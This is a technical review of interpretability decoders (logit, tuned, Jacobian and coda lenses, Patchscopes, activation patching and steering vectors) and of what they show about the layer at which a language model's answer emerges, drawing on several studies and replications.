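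The tuned lens's early "red" has at least three possible explanations. The state at layer 38 may contain the answer in a format that the Jacobian lens misses. The state may contain information about Mars, which the translator turns into a colour. Or the state may show only that the prompt asks for a colour, and "red" may be the translator's default. Gurnee and colleagues favour something like the last explanation, in which the lens infers what kind of token the answer will be and returns the most likely token of that kind. They call it "too good at its job". Prompts with the same structure but different answers could test this. If the tuned lens still returned "red" at layer 38 when the answer was "blue", it would be returning a default. The state would have to contain something specific to the answer if the lens returned "blue", but the test would not show whether the translator had translated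 the answer or computed it.

Their other examples show a similar pattern. On a prompt that asks in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the Jacobian lens and the logit lens both return "opposite", then "big" or "large", and then the Chinese answer, while the tuned lens returns the eventual output throughout. The tuned lens also returns the next letter on a protein sequence, and blank space on a poem and a face drawn in text characters. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate how the logit lens and the tuned lens fail, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

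### Recovering intermediate concepts

To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: multi-hop questions, associations, multilingual questions, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that appears neither in the input nor as the predicted output. They chose one position per prompt and counted a concept as recovered at k if a lens ranked it among its top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results across many values of k into one score, where 1 means that the lens always ranked the concept first.

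The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-hop questions and associations, and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token was just a full stop or a line break.

The test's design puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage. If a state clearly contains "Mars" but the model gives "Mars" a 1% probability as the next word, the tuned lens minimizes its training loss by also giving "Mars" 1%. The test then checks whether the lens finds "Mars", the word it was trained to suppress. This is fair for a researcher who wants to see intermediate steps, but it shows little about when the final answer becomes readable, because the test excludes the final answer and counts a hit at any layer.

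### Removing and swapping concepts

A lens may show a concept that plays no part in the model's computation, so the researchers also intervened on each lens's directions. In the ablation test, they removed the state's component along the direction that a lens assigns to the intermediate token, then measured how far the model's output distribution moved. On multi-hop questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's.

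The swap test exchanges one concept for another and leaves the rest of the state alone. For a source concept with direction a and a target concept with direction b, the steps are:

1. Find the amounts of a and b that together best account for the part of the state lying in their plane, for example 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant".
2. Exchange the two amounts, so that the state has 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".
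3. Run the rest of the model and check whether its answer changes accordingly.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such questions, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions produced the expected answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the comparison of lenses, these swaps succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions in all three models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the logit and tuned lenses are largely useless for intervention. That seems a little strong, since their directions had about half the effect in the ablation test.

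Another version of the swap bears on whether the answer is present early. Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate ("spider" for "ant") with swapping the answer ("8" for "6") over different ranges of layers. If the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. Because of this result, Nanda doubts the additive explanation, under which "France" and "Paris" would both reflect a general connection with France and the two swaps should work about equally well.

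This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate before it has the answer in a usable form, and therefore that an early "red" from a tuned lens often predicts the result of later computation. The evidence is not conclusive, because the answer swap also relies on the Jacobian lens. If an early state held "8" in a format the lens does not capture, swapping the lens's "8" for "6" would have no effect, and the answer would seem to appear later than it did.

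### Predicting the next token

Gurnee and colleagues compared each lens's distribution with the model's own next-token distribution, measuring the divergence between the two and how often their top tokens agreed. The tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every layer. The Jacobian lens predicted it worst, and through most of the network it diverged from the output more than the uncorrected logit lens did. The researchers consider this poor prediction a feature, because they think the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best expose the computation behind it.

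Each lens does best on the test closest to how it was built. The tuned lens is trained to minimize the same divergence that the next-token test measures. Ignoring normalization, the Jacobian lens's direction for a token is the one in which a small change to the state most increases that token's score on average, so interventions along these directions should have large effects. The causal results are still informative because they concern the effect of "spider" on the answer "8", and the lens's definition doesn't guarantee that a direction for saying "spider" will also change the number of legs.

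The tuned lens is better for finding how early a simple map can predict the model's output, while the Jacobian lens is better for showing which words a state inclines the model to say. With either lens, the layer where an answer first appears may not be the layer where the model settles on it. In the last few layers of Sonnet 4.5, the choice of lens hardly matters because the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all converge on the next token.

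### Why a missing token proves little

The state may contain "red" while the Jacobian lens still returns "Mars", and it may contain "Mars" while the tuned lens returns "red". "Mars", "big" and "nine" do appear in the tuned lens's readings at some layers, but they rank below predictions of the output, so whether they count as present depends on the criterion.

The Jacobian lens can miss information that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue them. The model broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length, yet no number appeared in the lens anywhere in the prompt. When they asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did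 not affect where the model broke its lines. The results were similar across eleven passages.

The prompt "The capital of France is" requires only one-step factual recall, which Gurnee and colleagues include among the tasks that can proceed without the concepts the Jacobian lens finds. If "Paris" appears late under that lens, the model may have been using the answer in another form at earlier layers.

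What the Jacobian lens misses seems to matter less for multi-step reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues used averages over other prompts to build an independent representation of each unstated intermediate concept, then split it into a part made up of a few Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the lens's directions at later layers.

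The early layers are the hardest to interpret. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. *R-Lens* proposes a modified backward pass that reduces the build-up of errors in the gradients, and claims that it gives clearer early readings and detects relevant concepts that the Jacobian lens misses entirely. If that is right, some concepts that seem absent from early layers are present, but the Jacobian lens fails to detect them.

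### Replications on open models

Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft of the paper, and he tested its findings with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. They averaged gradients over 25 prompts of 128 tokens, leaving out the first four tokens of each because their states were unusually large. They also wrote new test questions suited to the model's abilities. For each question, they compared how the Jacobian lens and the logit lens read the intermediate, and also tried reading or swapping the final answer instead. They did not include a tuned lens, so the replication does not test the tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead.

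The replication results were mixed. The multilingual test replicated for reading concepts and for interventions, and Nanda reports that the typing-error test replicated too. He counts the association test as a success despite low scores, because the questions accepted only one correct word and related words ranked much higher than others. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he says may be due to mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model.

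The multi-hop result is the most relevant to the question of translation or computation. Swapping the intermediate seemed to have a weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations are linearly related. If so, these are the facts an affine translator could look up most easily. But the result would also fit a model that already has the answer at those layers. Most of the evidence that intermediates precede answers therefore comes from Anthropic's own models, although Nanda finds the paper's central claims convincing.

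In an informal replication attempt on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer. The test measured the rank each lens gave to the model's own next token on 60 prompts. In the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the Jacobian lens was worse at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. In the 355-million-parameter version, the Jacobian lens was worse at 22 of 23 layers and ahead by a single rank at the other. Increasing the data from 30 to 150 sequences made no real difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's average rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to 400, still far behind the logit lens.

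A programming error is unlikely to explain the GPT-2 result, because the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the matrix was the identity, and its gradients matched direct measurements. The main test measures next-token prediction, and on that the result agrees with Anthropic's, since the Jacobian lens also loses to the logit lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a second test, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five positions further on, which is harder to explain because its definition explicitly includes later positions. Still, GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well, and neither test covered unspoken intermediate concepts. Testing for those would require multi-hop questions that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning, and models this small may not be able to answer many.

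## Decoders that run the state through more of the model

A decoder can reuse some of the model's own layers. This helps with states that the output matrix cannot decode, because later layers may be able to convert them into a form that it can. But these layers add computation, so an answer may appear early only because the decoder finished computing it. A variant of the logit lens reuses one layer, the coda lens reuses two, and Patchscopes can reuse any number.

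### Keeping the last layer

The variant that nostalgebraist proposed for GPT-Neo adds the update F(h) that the last layer computes from an intermediate state h, so the score for token v is

zℓ(v) = w(v) · N(h(ℓ, t) + F(h(ℓ, t)))

At layer 1 of the two-token model, only the last layer remains, so the variant runs the rest of the model. It gives Paris a probability of 0.88 on a France prompt, and the emergence layer moves from 2 to 1. In any model, a decoder that reuses the last k layers with their full context returns the model's own output when applied at layer L − k, whatever the state there contains. A first crossing at that layer therefore gives no information about the state.

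Belrose and colleagues tested the logit lens and the tuned lens on BLOOM-560M with and without the last layer. The tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity either way, so keeping the last layer does not replace training a translator. Belrose and colleagues also kept the last layer when they evaluated the tuned lens on GPT-Neo. The tuned lens's readable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B therefore came from an affine map followed by a whole transformer layer, which makes them weaker evidence that those states hold the information in a simple form.

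### The coda lens on Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the coda lens to Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs some of its layers repeatedly. Each token passes through two opening blocks, which are ordinary transformer layers like all the others, then several times through a loop of four blocks (R1 to R4), and finally through two closing blocks, the coda. With 16 passes through the loop, a state goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks.

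The coda lens takes the states from any block and sends them straight to the coda C:

z(v) = w(v) · N(C(N(s)))

Here s contains the states at every position, and the coda includes attention, so a reading at the last position can include information that the coda has just moved there from earlier positions.

Lu and colleagues gave Huginn 100 arithmetic questions of the type "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", told it to answer without writing out any steps, and tracked the rank of the token that it finally predicted. The logit lens ranked this token well at most blocks but poorly at every R4. The coda lens ranked it well at R4 and poorly elsewhere. The top five tokens from one example show the same contrast:

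| Block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | "5", "3", "1", "answer", "None" | "answer", "answers", "tru", "clarification", "spa" |
| R4 | "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

Across the 100 questions, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens at R4 could begin a number, but almost none at R1 and R2 could. A large share of the logit lens's top five tokens could begin a number at R1, R2 and R3, but almost none could at R4.

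Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 may use a different format because its output goes both to the coda and back to the start of the loop. The coda normally receives states only from R4, which would explain why the coda lens works there and fails elsewhere. Reusing more layers doesn't improve a decoder if those layers were trained on a different kind of input.

This makes it hard to define an emergence layer for Huginn. With the logit lens, the answer tends to disappear at every R4 block, so the last crossing would usually come after the final R4, even if the answer first appeared many passes earlier. With the coda lens, the first crossing would usually fall on an R4. To avoid these jumps, the researchers later read only R3 with the logit lens and only R4 with the coda lens. The two lenses then largely agreed on 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly. The intermediate and final results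 both rose quickly in the early passes, with no sign that the intermediate result came first.

### How Patchscopes works

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a more general decoder, which inserts a state into a second run of a model on a different prompt. (Researchers also use patching to test what a state does in the model's own run, but here the purpose is to read it.) A patching decoder has these settings, plus a mapping f between the two runs:

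| | Source run | Target run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | M | M* |
| Prompt | S | T |
| Token position | i | i* |
| Layer | ℓ | ℓ* |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the source model on the source prompt and save the state h at layer ℓ and position i.
2. Apply the mapping to get f(h).
3. Run the target model on the target prompt up to layer ℓ*.
4. Replace the state at position i* with f(h), run the remaining layers, and read the next token or let the model write a longer text.

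The mapping often leaves the state unchanged. An affine map can translate states between two models, and *Superscopes* (2025) proposes a mapping that amplifies features of the state before insertion.

To predict the next token, Ghandeharioun and colleagues use a token-identity prompt, which consists of random tokens that each repeat, followed by a placeholder:

cup → cup; seven → seven; ?

Suppose the source prompt is "The capital of France is" and the model has 40 layers. To read layer 20, the researcher replaces the layer-20 state at "?" in the second run with the layer-20 state at "is" from the source run. Layers 21 to 40 then process it, and the decoder returns the token with the highest score. The examples of repetition are meant to encourage the model to output whatever token the state represents.

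The logit lens is the special case in which the source and target models are the same, the mapping f leaves the state unchanged, and the target layer is the last one. No layers remain after the insertion, so only the normalization and the output matrix act on the state, and the target prompt makes no difference. If f is instead an affine map, the same settings give the tuned lens.

Patchscopes can run the state through many more layers than the coda lens can, but those layers can't access the source prompt. If the state at "is" doesn't identify France, they can't get that information from the word "France". With a fixed target prompt, the reading depends only on the inserted state, so the data-processing inequality still applies.

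### The next-token experiment

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the token-identity prompt with the logit lens and a learned affine map on LLaMA2-13B, Vicuna-13B, GPT-J-6B and Pythia-12B. They cut passages from the Pile at random points and used 2,000 examples for evaluation. One measure was precision, the share of examples on which the decoder's top token matched the model's final top token. The other was surprisal:

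surprisal = −log p(v̂)

where v̂ is the decoder's top token and p is the model's final distribution. A low surprisal means that the model also considered this token likely.

From layer 10 upwards, the token-identity prompt did better than the other decoders in all four models. The gain was largest at layers 18 to 22, where it reached 98%, which presumably means the score almost doubled. In the first ten layers all the decoders did poorly, with the token-identity prompt doing about as well as the logit lens and the affine map doing slightly better than both.

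The affine map in this comparison is weaker than the tuned lens that Belrose and colleagues trained. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call it a tuned lens, but they fitted it by least squares to the final hidden state:

minimize Σ ‖A h(ℓ) + b − h(L)‖², with the sum over training examples

The fit used 10,000 examples. A state in LLaMA2-13B has 5,120 numbers, so predicting each number of the final state takes 5,121 coefficients, which left only about two examples per coefficient. Belrose and colleagues used far more text and trained directly on the output distribution, so their lens might have closed some of the gap.

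The decoders also did different amounts of computation. Suppose the state at layer 20 contains "France" and "a capital is wanted", but the model retrieves "Paris" only at layer 25. The logit lens could not find "Paris" before layer 25 except by accident. The token-identity prompt might find it at layer 20, because the inserted state still passes through layer 25. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that early states usually carry the information needed for the prediction, even without their context. That conclusion is reasonable, but a state can carry this information before the model has made the prediction.

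### What the remaining layers can compute

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the insertion can add information, so the inserted state need not contain everything in the reading. They claim that the information can be decoded from the state with the help of that computation.

The distinction matters most when the target prompt contains a question. Another experiment inserted GPT-J's state at the last token of a name, such as "States" in "United States", at the end of a prompt like "The largest city in x". The decoder counted as correct if the next 20 tokens included the answer for at least one choice of target layer. Averaged over source layers, it found a country's currency 51% of the time and a company's chief executive 48% of the time, compared with 18% and 5% for a linear probe. But if the state identifies the United States, the layers after the insertion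 can retrieve "New York City". The first source layer at which this decoder returns that answer may therefore be the layer at which the state first identifies the country.

A patching decoder can return an answer that the model does not reach in its ordinary run. The researchers collected 46 two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script, for which Vicuna-13B could answer each step separately. The model answered only 20% of the combined questions. When the researchers took the state at the end of the phrase describing the company and inserted it into the part of the prompt that asks for the chief executive, the model answered 50%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because they counted a question as correct if any of the 40-layer model's 1,600 combinations of source and target layer worked, while the ordinary run had one attempt.

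Inserting the same source state at different target layers can show how much the remaining layers contribute. If "Paris" appears both when a researcher inserts a layer-10 state at layer 10 and when they insert it at layer 38, the two remaining layers are enough to produce it. A failure at layer 38 is harder to interpret. The decoder may need more layers to compute the answer, or layer 38 may be unable to process a state in layer 10's format.

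In the attribute experiment, success was highest when the source and target layers were both in the early to middle part of the model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the decline at late target layers to the placeholder's original states, which remain in the layers below the insertion, where the model can attend to them as it writes further tokens. This explanation does not apply to a single next token, because the model reads it directly from the replaced state. Yet when they predicted the next token by passing states from a smaller model to a larger one, inserting into an early layer of the larger model again worked best. Differences in format are also a less likely explanation there, because learned affine maps between the two models' layers should have corrected some of them. This suggests that the layers after the insertion contribute to the prediction, though the highest scores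 also tended to occur when the source and target layers were at similar depths.

The decoder also has more chances to produce the answer when any target layer counts. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran a similar attribute test on Llama-3.1-8B. When they accepted a correct answer from any target layer and averaged over source layers 1 to 15, Patchscopes scored 38% across six relations. With a state from layer 15 and only one target layer, the average was about 10%. The two figures also differ in source layers, but a researcher who accepts any target layer will tend to find answers at earlier layers.

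### What the target prompt contributes

The wording of the target prompt can also affect the emergence layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried five random sets of tokens in the token-identity prompt on LLaMA2-13B and found stable results, particularly in the upper layers. When they replaced the examples of repetition with padding, so that the inserted state followed no meaningful text, the prompt was less effective overall. The examples therefore help produce the reading, although it matters little which tokens they contain.

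When the decoder generates longer text, its output can describe the prompt instead of the patched state. To see how a model recognizes names, the researchers used a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by the placeholder "x". For "Paris Hilton" in Vicuna-13B, the descriptions progressed from a kind of pasta to the hotel chain and then to the socialite within the first six layers. From layer 7, the model described the "x" instead, for example as a "Placeholder for a variable or concept". Someone using a last-crossing rule would conclude that the model had lost track of Paris Hilton.

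Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used nearly the same prompt to find out when models retrieve each fact in a chain. On four-step questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly, they compared two averages:

| Entity | Position read | Average first layer |
|---|---|---|
| First intermediate entity | End of the subject | 5.6 |
| Final answer | End of the question | 4.2 |

The answer seems to appear at an earlier layer than the first step towards it. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that models work through such questions one step per group of layers.

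The early layers may partly reflect chance. Liu and colleagues warn that texts decoded from shallow layers are noisy and may mention the right entity by accident. They therefore repeated the analysis after filtering the texts by sentence similarity, and the order of the two entities stayed the same. But the first crossing is the earliest success in many attempts, so an answer that the decoder often mentions by chance will get a low layer number. For example, if many of the answers are well-known countries, a prompt that describes Syria and a South Korean company may lead the model to name the right country with little help from the state. Another reason for caution is that early states at the end of the question affected Llama3-8B's answers much less than states at the subject did.

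Inserting an unrelated state would show how often this happens. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a graded version of this control. The paper transfers states from a run in which the model writes out its reasoning to one in which it answers directly. The control then replaces the state in each successful transfer with another of the same length, at a chosen cosine similarity α to the original. One way to construct such a state is

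h′ = ‖h‖ (α d + √(1 − α²) r)

where d is the direction of h and r is a random direction at right angles to it, both of length one. At α = 1 this is the original state, and at α = 0 it is a random direction. If the decoder still returns the answer at α = 0, the answer does not come from the state.

However, a random direction is an easy test to pass, because it may be unlike the states the model normally produces, and the decoder may then return nonsense. A real state from the same layer of another prompt, as in the shuffling test for the tuned lens, is a stricter test. If the decoder still returns "Paris" when given a state from "The capital of Italy is", the answer comes from the target prompt or a default guess.

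### What the decoding model already knows

Patching decoders that write text can add facts from the decoding model's memory. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna-13B's states at layers 1 and 2 yielded a description of a country in the United Kingdom, while its layer-6 state yielded a description of Diana with the years of her birth and death, her marriage and her humanitarian work. Even if the layer-6 state contained only her name, the decoding model could have supplied the rest. Decoding Vicuna-7B's states with the larger Vicuna-13B generally gave better descriptions, but that could also be because the larger model knows more.

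Li and colleagues tested how much of a reading requires the state at all. They used the attribute test with Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, and compared Patchscopes with Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which inserts the states from all positions at a layer and trains the decoding model to answer questions about them. They also gave the same models just the input text and the question. The table shows average accuracy over the six relations:

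| Decoder | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Neither decoder did better on average than a model that saw only the text. Success on this test therefore cannot show that the decoders use information in the states beyond the text, though they may.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the states contain enough of the input text to explain the results. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from a single layer-15 state, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. With T5-Base, an older text model, as the reconstructor, this method beat Patchscopes on all six relations when Patchscopes used the same source layer and one target layer. For currencies, it scored 42% and Patchscopes scored 11%. A decoder that can recover the name "France" from a state can therefore answer "euro", whether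 or not the model that produced the state has retrieved the currency.

To separate the source model's knowledge from the decoder's, the researchers invented people with attributes such as a favourite food and fine-tuned the source model on their biographies. When both names and attributes were invented, Patchscopes and LIT scored 0% on all six attributes, although the source model had learned the facts. In another version, the researchers used real foods, sports and countries but shuffled them between people, so that a name no longer suggested the right answer. The decoder's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones that the source model had learned.

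In the reverse experiment, only the decoding model was trained on the invented people. A faithful decoder should score 0%, but Patchscopes scored 24–50% and LIT 12–45%, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, giving a random guess at least a 10% chance, and Patchscopes could try again at every target layer. Even so, the invented words must have come from the decoding model, because the source model was never trained on them.

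Better training can make such decoders draw more on the source model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoding models on about a million varied examples, including questions about hidden instructions and predictions of the surrounding text. They tested these decoders on their own version of the invented people with shuffled attributes. The source model saw only "My name is" and a name, and the decoding model had never learned the facts. In the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with it, and it reached 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores suggest that some answers came from the source model's states. They are still low compared with the source models' own accuracy of over 80% on open questions, although Karvonen and colleagues note that the facts may not be firmly encoded in the states.

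These decoders are not yet suitable for finding an emergence layer. They often guess wrongly and give an answer even when they have little evidence for it, so a single correct answer at an early layer means little unless we also know how often they guess correctly from unrelated states. Karvonen and colleagues also include the source layer's number in the decoder's prompt. A trained decoder could learn to answer differently for "Layer 10" and "Layer 30", so a researcher comparing layers would need to check that the reading changes with the state and not just with the number.

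## Testing by intervention when an answer is used and settled

Activation patching can show the layer at which an answer is used or settled without converting any hidden state into words. A researcher runs the model on two prompts with different answers, replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from the other, and checks which answer comes out. *pyvene* (2024), which presents a software library for such experiments, uses the prompts "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is" as its example. Patchscopes also transplants states, but into a prompt written to make the model describe them, whereas activation patching uses an ordinary prompt with its own answer.

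### Transplanting the last-position state

To date an answer, the researcher transplants the state at the last position, where the model makes its prediction:

1. Run the source prompt, for example "The capital of France is", and save the last-position state at every layer.
2. Run the target prompt, "The capital of Italy is", up to layer ℓ.
3. Replace its last-position state with the source state from layer ℓ, and run the remaining layers.
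4. Record which answer the model gives, then repeat for every layer and for many pairs of prompts.

The result is a transfer layer:

transfer layer = the smallest ℓ such that a transplant at any layer from ℓ to L yields the source's answer

The model still answers "Rome" at layer 0, where the two states are identical, and must answer "Paris" at layer L, where the transplant replaces the whole prediction. Every such pair therefore has a transfer layer, and only its location is informative.

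In the two-token model, the France state at layer 1 is (0, 2). What happens when it replaces the Italy state depends on how layer 2 works. The swapping and threshold versions of layer 2 both turn (0, 2) into (2, 0). Now consider a third version, a re-reading layer, which uses attention to look up the country's name in the prompt. It adds (2, −2) if the name is France and (−2, 2) if it is Italy, whatever the last-position state contains. All three versions behave identically on ordinary prompts, but the transplant separates the third from the other two:

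| Layer 2 | Final state after the transplant at layer 1 | Output | Transfer layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | (2, 0) | Paris 0.88 | 1 |
| Threshold | (2, 0) | Paris 0.88 | 1 |
| Re-reading | (−2, 4) | Rome 0.998 | 2 |

The tuned lens gives Paris at layer 1 in all three cases because it reads the same states in each. The transplant also tests whether the rest of the model uses the state to choose the city. In the re-reading version, the rest of the model does not use it for that.

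Constant predictions, which made the tuned lens output "Paris" at layer 0, are also less of a problem with interventions. A transplant at layer 0 leaves the answer as "Rome", because it cannot transfer a preference that all prompts already share.

### Changing the question

With the swapping layer, the transfer layer is 1 whether (0, 2) stands for Paris or for France, since the remaining layer can produce Paris from either. A target prompt that asks a different question can help to separate the two. Suppose the two-token model also had words for languages, and we put the France state into "The language of Italy is". Four answers are possible:

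| Output | Subject comes from | Question comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | Target | Target |
| French | Source | Target |
| Rome | Target | Source |
| Paris | Source | Source |

An output of "French" suggests that the state held the subject and that later layers combined it with the question in the target prompt. An output of "Paris" suggests that the state held the answer.

Neither inference is certain. The model could also output "Paris" from a state that holds France and the fact that a capital is wanted, if later layers still look up the city. It could output "French" even when the state already holds Paris, because the state may also hold France, and later layers may use only the part that fits the new question. They might even derive "French" from "Paris". A clear "Paris" therefore shows that the state determines the answer by the layer tested, but the model may retrieve the answer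 later.

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, found a result similar to the output "Rome" in real models. Their prompts combined a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as a question about where the story takes place. In Pythia-2.8b, transplants before layer 13 left the target's own answer in place, and transplants after layer 27 produced the source's answer. Transplants between those layers made the model answer the source's question from the target's story. For example, if the source asked for the city and the target told a story about Bob in Paris, the output was "Paris", even though the target asked something else.

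They interpret this to mean that, at the last position, middle layers process the request and late layers retrieve the answer from the context. To test this more widely, they imposed the split on 18 models by giving the early layers access only to the request and the later ones only to the context. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the correct answer kept more than 70% of its original probability.

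Two prompts that ask the same question would hide the middle stage. If both ask for a capital, moving only the question from one to the other doesn't change the output, which is the target's own answer both before and after the question has reached the last position. A researcher would see a single switch from "Rome" to "Paris" and might conclude that the last position held nothing relevant to the answer before that switch.

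*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar sequence for questions in which a Llama model adds an offset to a day of the week. Transplants suggest that the offset reaches the last position at layer 15, while the answer can be transferred from about layer 18. Replacing the state at the starting day's position has no effect after layer 17, which suggests that attention in layer 18 copies the day to the last position. The answer therefore becomes transferable at about the layer where the day and the offset are first both present at the last position. The paper also considers whether the model computes the answer there or copies it from elsewhere, which cannot be determined from the transfer layer alone.

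### From sentiment labels to exam answers

Gupta and colleagues used a transplant to check a conclusion they had drawn from the tuned lens. They argue that when a task allows only a few answers, the model first moves all the permitted labels to the top of its ranking and then chooses among them. Their source prompts came from SST, a sentiment dataset with the labels "positive" and "negative", and their target prompts came from MMLU, a set of exam questions with the options A, B, C and D. They moved the state at the position where the model generates its answer from the source run to the same layer of the target run.

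Pythia-6.9B still answered the exam question with one of the four letters after a transplant at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a transplant beyond the transition.

The researchers compared this transition with the tuned lens transition, which they defined as the first layer where the top-ranked tokens are exactly the permitted labels. These are the top four tokens for MMLU, which must be the four letters, and the top two for SST, which must be "positive" and "negative". The average lens transition agreed with the transplant in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. Since the transplant does not use the lens's translators, this agreement is some evidence that the tuned lens detects a real change in how these models process the prompt. The agreement supports the lens's readings around the middle of the network more than those in the first few layers, where Gupta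 and colleagues found mostly frequent words.

The two measures disagreed in Llama3-8B, where the lens transition came too late. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to tokens that kept the criterion from being met. On sentiment prompts, "neutral" ranked among the top choices around the transition, although it is not a permitted label. In their example, it is still second at layer 28, and "negative" replaces it at layer 29. On MMLU, three of the four letters reached the top four much earlier than all four did, and sometimes one of the options appeared in lower case.

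This explanation is plausible. If it is correct, the disagreement comes from the criterion rather than the decoder, and counting "neutral" and lower-case letters as hits should move the lens transition to the layer found by the transplant. The paper does not report this test, and a criterion chosen after seeing the disagreement would need checking on other models or tasks.

The experiment finds the layer at which any label from a set appears, and a particular answer may appear at a different layer. An output of "positive" counts as a sentiment label even if the source prompt's answer was "negative". It might also be a default, because "positive" was on average the leading label on sentiment prompts until the last layer of Pythia-6.9B. To find the layer at which the particular answer appears, researchers could use some source prompts whose answer is "positive" and others whose answer is "negative",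 and count a transplant as successful only if the output matches the source prompt's answer.

### Steering without a readable answer

An intervention can produce the right answer at a layer where no lens finds it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* shows this with function vectors, which capture the difference that worked examples make to a model's state. To construct one for capitals, the paper takes the average last-position state on 15 prompts that include examples of countries and capitals, and subtracts the average on the same 15 prompts without examples:

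FV = average of h(with examples) − average of h(without examples)

It then adds the vector to the state on a new prompt that has no examples:

h′ = h + α · FV

where α sets the strength. The study covers 12 tasks, from capitals and antonyms to plurals and first letters, and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

The paper counts steering as successful if accuracy exceeds 10%, and an answer as decodable if the logit lens ranks it in the top ten on more than 10% of prompts at its best layer. The 72 combinations of task and model divide as follows:

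| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

Among cases with a factual answer, the most striking result came from questions about capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy with the best wording of the question, while the capital appeared in the logit lens's top ten on at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer.

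The paper also tried a restricted tuned lens, whose translator multiplies each number in the state by its own factor and adds a constant. A separate count found 14 cases that were steerable but undecodable, and this lens raised only one of them above the threshold, from 4.7% to 12.8%. For capitals in Llama, the result stayed at 5.6%. The paper concludes that differences in format between layers do not explain the gap.

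This kind of translator is too limited to support that conclusion, because its matrix is diagonal and cannot rotate a state or combine its numbers. Suppose a state recorded the capital in a third number that the output matrix ignores. The diagonal map could scale this number but could not move it to a place the output matrix uses, whereas an ordinary tuned lens could. The paper also fitted each translator by squared error, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues did with their affine map, and used only about 8,000 states. The fit reduced the error by an average of only 2.8% in Gemma and 10.8% in Llama, and the layers with the largest corrections tended to become less readable. The paper suggests that squared error favours the directions that vary most, which carry mainly syntax and position.

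Nonlinear probes, which are stronger decoders, did recover some of the missing information. They found the answer better than control probes trained on shuffled labels in five of the ten cases in the table, including capitals in Llama. In the other five, they did no better than the controls.

Another problem is that the main comparison uses different runs for steering and decoding. The lens readings come from prompts without the vector, on which Llama's base model names the right capital only 8% of the time, so a lens can hardly be expected to find the right answer in most of them. The paper also reports readings taken after adding the vector, but the best result for capitals was still only 7.8%.

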